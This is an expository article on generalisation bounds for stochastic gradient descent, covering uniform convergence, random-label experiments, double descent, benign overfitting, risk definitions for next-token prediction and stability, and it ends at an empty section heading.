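# Generalisation bounds for stochastic gradient descent on sequential data, and why they are hard to obtain for language models

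## What a generalisation bound says and how a language model is trained

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Statistical learning theory, the field that studies these bounds, began with the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and took much of its vocabulary from Leslie Valiant's 1984 "probably approximately correct" framework. The bounds are often good enough to use for models with a handful of adjustable numbers. Neural networks have millions or billions of these numbers, called weights, which is enough to memorise a training set, and the classical bounds then guarantee nothing.

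Generalisation bounds are harder to obtain for language models, the networks that predict the next piece of a text. Their training examples depend on one another, since each word of a text depends on the words before it. The same weights also act at every position, so a small change to one weight can disturb every prediction. Engineers train these networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a long series of small corrections to the weights, or with close relatives of it. An ideal bound would follow from that training procedure and give a useful number for the finished model.

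### Risk, gap and excess risk

Take a model with weights $w$ and a loss $\ell(w; z)$, a number that grows as the model does worse on the data point $z$. In image classification $z$ is a picture with its label, and the loss may simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *population risk* $R$ is the expected loss on a new point from the same source. The *training risk* $\hat R_S$ is the average loss on the $n$ points of the training set $S$:

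$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ell(w; z)], \qquad \hat R_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; z_i).$$

The *generalisation gap* is $R(w) - \hat R_S(w)$. The population risk cannot be computed because the distribution behind the data is unknown, but the training risk can be computed from the training set. Theorists therefore write the population risk as the training risk plus the gap, as *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) does, and try to bound the gap.

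A model can have a small gap and still perform badly. A model that ignores its input and guesses at random does equally badly on old and new data, so its expected gap is zero. *Excess risk* measures what the gap does not, namely the population risk of the trained model minus the lowest population risk that any model of the same class could reach. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, makes a related point about numerical certificates. If a bound guarantees, with 99% probability, a risk of at most 0.12, we still don't know whether more data would lower that figure or whether the class contains nothing better.

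The basic theory assumes that the training points are independent draws from one distribution and that new points come from that same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates a violation of the second assumption with a language model that is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy can change dramatically, even though both are in English. The independence assumption holds even less well for text, since neighbouring words depend on each other.

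### Ten thousand test points

The simplest bound concerns a model that somebody fixed before looking at the data. Its losses on $n$ independent test points behave like $n$ flips of a biased coin, and the question is how far the observed frequency can stray from the bias. Hoeffding's inequality answers it. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\left|R(w) - \hat R_S(w)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

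With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$. A classifier that misclassifies 8% of the test points therefore has a true error rate between about 6.6% and 9.4%, with 95% confidence. This margin does not depend on the number of weights, and four times as many test points would halve it.

The test-set formula does not carry over to the training set, as the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains. Call a dataset misleading for a model if the model's average loss on it is far from the population risk. For any fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that misleading datasets are rare, but it doesn't identify them, and they differ from model to model. Because training chooses the model after the dataset is drawn, the inequality doesn't rule out that every dataset is misleading for the model trained on it.

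Seldin gives an example in which this happens. A learner predicts from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the learner observes $n$ of them, and the class of candidate models contains every possible table from numbers to answers. Some table fits the observed students perfectly, so the training risk is zero. For at least the other half of the students, the table's answers are no better than random guesses, so the population risk is at least $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, however large $n$ is.

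The standard solution is to require the inequality to hold for all candidates simultaneously. If there are $M$ of them, we can give each a failure probability of $\delta/M$, and the margin becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/(2n)}$, which depends on $M$ only through its logarithm. Picking the best of a million models on 10,000 points widens the margin from 0.014 to about 0.030. For neural networks, even this logarithmic dependence is too much. A network with one million weights of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the margin on the same 10,000 points is about 24, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. More refined bounds try to avoid counting every possible setting, for instance by showing that the trained model would hardly change if one training example were different (uniform stability). These bounds must account for the fact that networks that fit their training data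 with zero error (interpolation) often still predict well.

A separate test set is the right way to certify one finished model, and few bounds will beat it. But the thesis points out that a hold-out bound explains nothing, since its only basis for expecting the model to do well on unseen data is that the model did well on other unseen data. A test set also becomes less reliable when it is reused. Seldin stresses that whether data are a test set depends on how people use them, not on what they are called. Someone who compares two methods on the test set and keeps the winner has used it for selection, so the winner's score is biased. In practice the damage can be mild. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than one hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions, where participants score themselves repeatedly on the same hold-out set. They compared the public rankings with final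 rankings on data that the organisers used once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### In expectation or with high probability

Hoeffding's inequality is a high-probability bound. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) give the general form of such a bound, in which the gap is at most $C/n^{\alpha}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set. The capacity $C$ measures how rich the model class or the algorithm is, and the exponent $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, with $\alpha = 1/2$ for Hoeffding's inequality.

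A bound in expectation limits only the average gap over all the training sets that could have been drawn. Many results on SGD are of this type, as is the bound for next-token prediction in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026). Such bounds are weaker because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. A high-probability bound is more specific. As *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes, it holds with a stated probability for the training set actually observed. Excess risk is never negative for a model inside the class, so Markov's inequality gives a crude conversion from the first kind of bound to the second. For example, an expected excess risk of 0.01 implies that at most one training set in twenty leads to an excess risk above 0.2. That limit is twenty times the expected value, which is typical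 of how much the distinction can matter to someone who has trained only one model.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Training starts from random weights $w_0$ and lowers the training risk step by step. At step $t$ the algorithm takes a *batch* $B_t$, a small set of training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves against it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_w \ell(w_t; z_i).$$

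The positive number $\eta_t$ is the *step size*, or learning rate. If the batch is the whole training set, this is ordinary gradient descent. With smaller batches, each step needs less computation but is noisier. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of batches. One *pass*, or epoch, uses every training example once, so with a million examples and batches of a thousand, a pass takes a thousand steps. Training an image classifier commonly takes many passes, while training a language model often uses most of the text only once, which helps the theory a good deal.

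If no gradient is longer than $L$ (the Lipschitz constant of the loss), the updates leave the weights at most $L\sum_t \eta_t$ from where they started, so a short run with small steps can reach only a small part of the space. A count of all possible weight settings does not account for this limit. Most language models, however, are trained with Adam, a variant that rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. Theorems about the plain update do not automatically apply to Adam.

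### Predicting the next token

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of $V$ items. $V$ is typically 30,000 to 100,000, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026). A *document* is one complete text $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The *context* of token $x_t$, written $x_{<t}$, consists of the earlier tokens that the model takes as input. In the paper's example, a good model assigns a high probability to "was" after the context "Yesterday, the weather".

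The calculation begins with a table, the *embedding matrix*, which holds one learned vector for each vocabulary item. The model replaces every token of the context by its vector, wherever the token occurs, and the layers of the network combine these vectors into a single vector $h_t$. A second table, sometimes the same one again, holds a vector $u_v$ for each item $v$ that might come next. The inner product $s_v = u_v \cdot h_t$ is that item's output score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

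$$p_w(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{s_k}}.$$

The loss is the *cross-entropy*, $-\ln p_w(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token that came next. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if it gave it one per cent. The model makes a prediction at every position in each document, and SGD adds up the gradients from all of these predictions, so many positions in the same batch contribute to the gradient for a frequent token's embedding.

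Unlike an error rate, cross-entropy has no upper limit. It goes to infinity as the probability of the true token goes to zero, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a bounded loss, does not apply. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the loss by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, $(1-\alpha)\,p_w + \alpha/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For $V = 50{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the loss on any token is at most $\ln(V/\alpha) \approx 15.4$ nats, and the mixing raises it by at most about 0.01 nats. The bound then applies to the smoothed model instead of the original, which is a minor drawback.

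### What "test error" means for text

It is clear what a new data point is for photographs, but for text there are at least three possible definitions, and researchers use all of them under similar names.

*Fresh-document risk* is the expected loss per token on a new document from the same source. Most people mean this when they ask whether a language model generalises. Lotfi and colleagues bound it by treating each document as one data point, whose loss is the average over its tokens. Kong and colleagues also test on new documents but, as a simplification, score only the last token of each. If the documents are independent, the earlier calculation still applies, and ten thousand held-out documents are enough to estimate the smoothed model's fresh-document risk to within $15.4 \times 0.0136 \approx 0.21$ nats, with 95% confidence. Bounds from the training data are difficult because the sample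 size is the number of documents, not the number of tokens. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, observe that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

*Token-wise risk* keeps the training text and redraws only the next token at each position:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_w(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\middle|\, x_{<i}\right].$$

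The contexts $x_{<i}$ are the ones in the training data, and $X_i$ is a fresh draw of what might have followed. The sample size $m$ is now the number of tokens, which runs to billions or trillions. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) introduced bounds of this kind for large models in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They state that the guarantee does not extend to contexts outside the training data, but argue that it is still informative, since many different tokens could follow most contexts and a model cannot do well on the redrawn tokens by reproducing the originals. They also estimated the token-wise risk of GPT-2 models of several sizes and found correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% with the models' accuracy and perplexity on other tasks. This is weak evidence for their argument, because the comparison covers only a few sizes of one model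 family, in which nearly everything improves with size, and the redrawn tokens came from a larger language model rather than their true source.

*Continuation risk* is the loss on whatever comes next in the same stream, given everything so far. It is the natural measure for time series, and it also fits a corpus in a meaningful order, such as product reviews sorted by date, where Seldin suggests training on earlier reviews and validating on later ones. If the stream's dependence on its past fades quickly (fast mixing), a distant stretch of the continuation is nearly a fresh sample, but the next few hundred tokens still depend on what came before.

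A bound on one of these quantities need not bound another. Suppose a model gives the correct probabilities in every context of the training text but, in any other context, puts nearly all its probability on a wildly wrong token. Its token-wise risk is the lowest possible, but its fresh-document risk is enormous, because a context of more than a few dozen tokens hardly ever occurs twice. Or suppose the stream stops in the middle of a chess manual. A model that predicts only chess text will have a low continuation risk for a while and a high fresh-document risk. Real training is unlikely to produce models like these, but a proof has to rule them out. Finzi and colleagues, whose own bounds are token-wise, write that the step to full sequences "remains to be more fully understood".

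Engineers cut the corpus into chunks of equal length for training, but this does not solve the problem, because chunks of the same document are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues note that one can prove a valid bound by drawing chunks at random from the finished corpus, but the bound then applies to other chunks of that corpus, not to new text.

### Vacuous bounds

A correct bound can be too loose to be useful. For classification, Valle-Pérez and Louis call a bound vacuous if it allows an error above 100%. In work on language models, a bound is vacuous if it exceeds the loss from random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 items, a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats (15.6 bits) on every token of any text, without any training. An upper bound of 12 nats on the risk of a trained model is therefore vacuous.

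A bound below 10.8 nats can still be weak. Finzi and colleagues give about 2 nats per token as a typical training risk, which corresponds to choosing among $e^2 \approx 7$ equally likely tokens; at 9 nats, the choice is among about 8,000. In the token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues applied their bound to a table of token frequencies, which uses no context, and obtained 11.3 bits, or 7.8 nats. A bound of 9 nats for a large transformer would therefore be non-vacuous but weaker than the bound for the frequency table.

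## Zero training error with low test error

A bound for a finite list of models charges for every candidate separately, even if thousands of them make the same predictions. Classical learning theory avoids this waste by measuring the *capacity* of the model class $\mathcal H$, which depends only on the patterns of predictions that its members can produce. One measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis: the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Another is the *Rademacher complexity*. Attach a fair coin flip $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ to each of the $n$ training inputs, and ask how well the best member of the class can match the flips:

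$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal H) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal H}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

If the models output $\pm 1$, the complexity is 1 for a class that can fit every labelling and 0 for a class with a single member. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

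where the expectation is over the training inputs. Theorists call such a simultaneous guarantee *uniform convergence*.

The classical advice on model size follows from this inequality. A larger class allows a lower training risk but has a larger capacity term, so the population risk should first fall and then rise as the class grows. A model that fits its training data perfectly should be well past the size that minimises population risk.

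### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this advice on image classifiers. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, replaced all the training labels with random ones, and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. There was nothing left to learn, but the networks fitted the labels anyway. These are the results without any explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights:

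| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

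On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels with settings that had not been retuned for the task. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

A bound that depends only on the network, the training algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for true labels and random labels. The Inception network's generalisation gap is about 90 percentage points with random labels, so the bound must be at least about 0.9 even for true labels, where the gap is 14 points. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have this problem because a class of functions that fits random labels has a complexity close to 1.

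*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment rules out the possibility that SGD can reach only a small class of simple functions, however many weights the network has. A small class would have a small gap between training and test error, so random labels would have to produce a high *training* error, and they don't. Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the low test error either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels by only about three points, to 89.05%.

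Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, including the wrong labels. Their test error rose gradually with the share of random labels, so they were still learning from the labels left intact.

### Restricting the class to what SGD finds

After these experiments, theorists tried to tighten uniform bounds by considering only the networks that SGD finds on real data. Many of the new bounds replace the number of weights with a norm, such as the distance between the trained and initial weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change as the training set size $n$ grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one example per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training data correctly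 by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the norms grew with $n$, and two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Bounds that grow with more data can hardly explain why more data lowers the test error, though this growth is not universal, since the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which every bound of this type must fail. Each input has two parts. The first is $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second, $x_2$, is noise, consisting of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. A linear classifier $h(x) = w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$ starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which gives

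$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_{2,i}.$$

On a new point, the first part contributes $4y$ to the output, and the second contributes noise with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$, or roughly 1 if $D = 1000n$. The classifier then misclassifies fewer than 1 in 10,000 new points. On a training point, $w_2$ contains that point's own noise vector, which adds about $32y$. The output is about $36y$, so the training error is zero.

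If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training point and keep the labels, the output becomes roughly $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier gets every reversed point wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original.

A uniform bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of all possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all datasets, neither the dataset nor its reversed version is excluded. The bound must therefore cover some classifier whose true error is at most a tiny $\varepsilon$ but whose error on one of the remaining datasets is 1. This makes the bound at least $1 - \varepsilon$, even if the class contains only classifiers that this algorithm produces and that predict almost perfectly.

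The same thing happened in an actual neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point.

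The theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training risk can exceed the population risk. Existing techniques give two-sided bounds, but the argument would not apply to a purely one-sided technique. The theorem also does not cover training with an explicit penalty on large weights. Deleting $w_2$ leaves a classifier that has very few weights, predicts well and has a good uniform bound, but that bound does not apply to the classifier that training produced.

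Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, built their reply on this kind of substitution. They compare the trained model $\hat h$ with a *surrogate* $Q$, a related model that may fit the training data less well, and split the expected gap into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat h) - \hat R_S(\hat h)] = \mathbb{E}[R(\hat h) - R(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[R(Q) - \hat R_S(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(Q) - \hat R_S(\hat h)].$$

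Uniform convergence is needed only to control the middle term. In their main example, the inputs are strings of $2d$ random bits, and the classifier is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. Its training error is zero and its true error is negligible, but the uniform bound for its class is close to 1, for the same reason as before. The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of every training string and averages over their possible values. With a million strings of 1,000 bits, discarding 40 bits of each lets their theorem bound the expected gap by about 0.00005.

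The reply shows that a proof can still use uniform convergence as one step. It does not refute Nagarajan and Kolter, whose result concerns uniform bounds applied directly to the trained model. Most of the work in such a proof is finding the surrogate. This is easy in the example because the classifier's errors are known exactly, which is not true of a trained deep network.

### Double descent

If a model can fit its training data exactly and still have low test error, the classical U-shaped risk curve must be incomplete. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) proposed a longer curve and named it *double descent*. As the number of weights grows, the test risk first falls and then rises, as in the classical curve. It peaks near the point where the model can just fit the training data, then falls again.

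Linear regression shows the mechanism in exact numbers. Suppose there are $n = 100$ examples, $p$ independent standard Gaussian features, and noise of variance 1 in the labels. For $p < n$ we take the least-squares solution. For $p > n$ infinitely many solutions fit the data exactly, and we take the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. Fitting the noise then adds the following amount to the expected squared error on new data:

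$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ for } p < n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ for } p > n+1.$$

With 50 features this is about 1.0, with 95 it is 23.8, and with 105 it is 25. With 200 features it falls back to 1.0, and with 1,000 it is 0.11. Near $p = n$ there is hardly any choice of solution, and the weights must become very large to match the noise. With many more features than examples, small weights are enough.

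The smallest-norm solution also shrinks the signal. In this example it keeps, on average, only a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of the true weight vector, so with 1,000 features it loses 90%. Interpolation is harmless only if the features are unequal, with the signal in a few strong directions and the noise spread over many weak ones.

### When fitting noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made this condition precise. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Write $s_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ for the total variance after the first $k$ directions. Two quantities measure how many directions effectively remain:

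$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}.$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both are simply the number of remaining directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

to the excess risk, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating $k^*$ important weights from $n$ examples. The second is the cost of memorising the noise, and it is small if there are many more weak directions than examples. A separate condition protects the signal: $r_0$, the total variance divided by the largest one, must be small compared with $n$.

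For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten directions with variance 1, and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then $r_0 = 20$, $k^* = 10$ and $R_{10} = 100{,}000$ (for any $b$ up to 100), so the noise adds about $(0.01 + 0.01)\sigma^2 = 0.02\sigma^2$, up to the constants. The model fits every noisy label exactly by making small adjustments in the weak directions. A new input has almost no overlap with those adjustments, so they hardly affect the model's prediction for it.

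These conditions are strict. With infinitely many directions and variances that decay like $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$, which means the variances decay just fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are easier to meet in finite dimensions. Even if the original variances decay exponentially, adding a small, equal amount of noise in every direction can make overfitting benign, provided that the dimension grows faster than the sample size $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small.

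In the same regression problem, Negrea and colleagues proved that direct uniform convergence fails. Their surrogate is the solution that the same inputs would give with noiseless labels. After correcting an error in their first version, they needed essentially the same conditions as Bartlett and colleagues, so they obtained a different proof of a similar result. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for norms other than the Euclidean norm, such as the sum of the absolute weights, benign overfitting can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian. The conditions for the Euclidean norm therefore may not apply to training methods that favour another kind of solution.

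### The same behaviour outside deep learning

Linear regression can interpolate noise and still predict well, so the puzzle is not specific to neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the puzzle never required a new theory. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the power of $x$. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple function, but it can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical model, reproduces the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR10, with zero training error and a gradual loss of test accuracy. According to Wilson, double descent was already in the physics literature in 1989.

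His explanation is that a model class can be enormous as long as the learner prefers simple members of it, and he points to a bound that reflects this preference. The union bound in the previous section gave each of $M$ models the same share $\delta/M$ of the failure probability. One can instead choose unequal shares $P(h)\delta$ before seeing the data, with larger shares for simpler models. The margin for model $h$ becomes

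$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\ln(1/P(h))$ is essentially the model's code length, converted from bits to nats. This bound, unlike the Rademacher bound, distinguishes true labels from random ones. A model that reproduces $n$ random labels from ten categories must contain about $n \ln 10$ nats of information about them. Its margin is therefore at least about $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2} \approx 1.07$, which is vacuous, as it should be. For true labels the model may have a much shorter description. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of weights, at 95% confidence.

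Wilson is right that the phenomena are not unique to deep learning and that an old type of bound can accommodate them, but the difficulty Nagarajan and Kolter raise remains. They show that their argument also covers bounds that differ from model to model, and PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over a distribution of models. In their linear example, a short description would have to omit $w_2$, and the guarantee would then apply to the shortened classifier. The strong numerical certificates likewise apply to compressed networks.

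Wilson also disputes how much SGD contributes to generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes double descent as a probable consequence of the training algorithm's preference for certain solutions. Wilson replies that gradient descent on the full training set generalises nearly as well as SGD in large image networks. Researchers have also obtained competitive results by drawing random weights until the training loss was low. In his view, most weight settings that fit the data well also generalise, so nearly any method of finding one would work. If so, a bound derived from the steps of SGD could be correct and still miss the main reason the network generalises. However, the evidence comes from image classifiers, and random search is not feasible for a large language model.

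### Why text is different

An image usually has one correct label, whereas most contexts in a text have several plausible continuations. Even a perfect language model therefore has a positive loss on new text, equal to the average entropy of the next token given its context. In a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss does not approach zero either, and the gap between training and test loss stays small. Wilson notes that many large language models are not overparametrised. They can have far more weights than training documents but still fewer than training tokens.

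Interpolation also needs a different definition. If the corpus contains "I like dogs" and "I like cats", no model can give probability 1 to both continuations of "I like". The lowest possible training loss is the entropy of the corpus's next-token frequencies, and a model reaches it by reproducing those frequencies in every context. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, asked how many contexts a model can match. Each distribution over $V$ tokens has $V-1$ free numbers, so a smooth model with $k$ weights can match arbitrary distributions in at most $k/(V-1)$ contexts. They proved that a one-layer transformer reaches this limit up to a constant factor, if enough of its weights are in the feed-forward part.

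In their construction, the embeddings and the attention layer turn each distinct context into a distinct number. The hidden layer, which has at least as many units as there are contexts, turns these numbers into linearly independent vectors. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the output weights. Madden and colleagues also trained small transformers on up to 1,000 children's stories, cut to ten tokens each, with at most 2,637 distinct contexts. The number of weights needed to come within 1% of the lowest possible loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of contexts, so ordinary training found an interpolating solution at close to the smallest model size for which one exists.

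For 10 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 200,000 contexts, whereas a corpus of a trillion tokens has many billions. The limit applies to arbitrary next-token distributions, so it does not rule out interpolation. Most long contexts occur only once, and to fit one of these, the model only has to put nearly all the probability on the token that followed. The theorem does not give the number of such contexts a transformer can memorise.

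Memorising unpredictable details of the training text would raise the token-wise risk, as Lotfi and colleagues argued. Suppose two continuations are equally likely and the model assigns probability 99% to the one in the training text and 1% to the other. Its expected loss on a redrawn token is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.99 - \tfrac12\ln 0.01 \approx 2.3$ nats, compared with 0.69 for the correct probabilities. The model's fresh-document risk could still be low in principle, if the memorised details had as little effect on new contexts as the weak directions have in linear regression.

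### What happens when text is repeated

Experiments with repeated text suggest that overfitting in language models is usually not benign. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier pretraining results in which a few passes over a fixed corpus were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, but returns fell sharply after that. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the value of further repetition falls towards zero, and held-out loss eventually rises again.

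*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this rise for models with 300 million weights trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens. Larger models did not produce a second descent in the range tested. Even with the number of passes and the step size tuned separately for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights had a higher loss than one with 600 million. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that larger models overfit faster on repeated data. These results concern particular training recipes, and a second descent might appear at sizes that nobody has tried.

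The usual formulas for predicting a language model's loss do not account for overfitting on repeated data. They add one term for model size and another for data size, so they predict that increasing either always lowers the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* adds a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions and is larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which model size and data size interact, and it fits repeated-data experiments substantially better than the additive formulas. Both formulas are fitted to measurements and provide no guarantees, though at least one compression bound also predicts overfitting under repetition.

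Regularisation helps more with repeated text than it did in the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* reports that an unusually strong penalty on large weights reduced overfitting by about 70%. Xu and colleagues randomly masked parts of the input during training and estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. A useful bound for repeated text would have to account for both the number of passes and the regularisation, so it could not rely on a measure of the network's capacity alone.

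## Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Stability bounds depend on how much the trained model changes when one training example changes, rather than on what the network could represent. If training would have produced nearly the same model without a given example, the model cannot have gained much by memorising it, so it should do about as well on new data as on its training data. The number of training steps appears explicitly in these bounds, but the number of weights does not.

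### Replacing one example

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the version of this idea that most work on SGD uses. Let $A(S)$ be the model that the algorithm $A$ produces from the training set $S$. The algorithm is *$\varepsilon$-uniformly stable* if, for all datasets $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$ that differ in one example, and for every point $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

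The expectation averages over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order of the examples. An algorithm that ignores its data has $\varepsilon = 0$. The learner that memorises a table of student numbers and guesses at random for unseen students has $\varepsilon \ge \tfrac12$, however many students it observes, because removing one student from the training set turns a correct answer for that student into a coin flip.

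The expected generalisation gap of a stable algorithm is at most $\varepsilon$. To prove this, draw a training set $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ and $n$ more independent points $z_1', \dots, z_n'$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the set $S$ with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. The model $A(S)$ has never seen $z_i'$, so its expected loss there is the expected population risk. The points $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have interchangeable roles, so the expected loss of $A(S)$ on its own training point $z_i$ equals the expected loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$. Subtracting gives

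$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S)) - \hat R_S(A(S))\big] = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}); z_i')\big].$$

Each term on the right compares two models on the same point. Their training sets differ in one example, so each term is at most $\varepsilon$. The swap requires independent examples, so dependent data need a different argument.

The equation is exact. A bound becomes loose only when we replace the average on the right with the worst case over all datasets and points. *On-average stability* keeps the average. By this measure, the linear classifier for which Nagarajan and Kolter showed that uniform convergence fails is very stable. If we remove a training point, the output on that point changes from about $36y$ to about $4y$, and its sign is wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

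Bousquet and Elisseeff applied their definition to methods with an explicit penalty, such as support vector machines. Their analysis concerns the exact minimiser of a training objective, whereas SGD stops at an approximate solution that depends on the path it took.

### Two runs side by side

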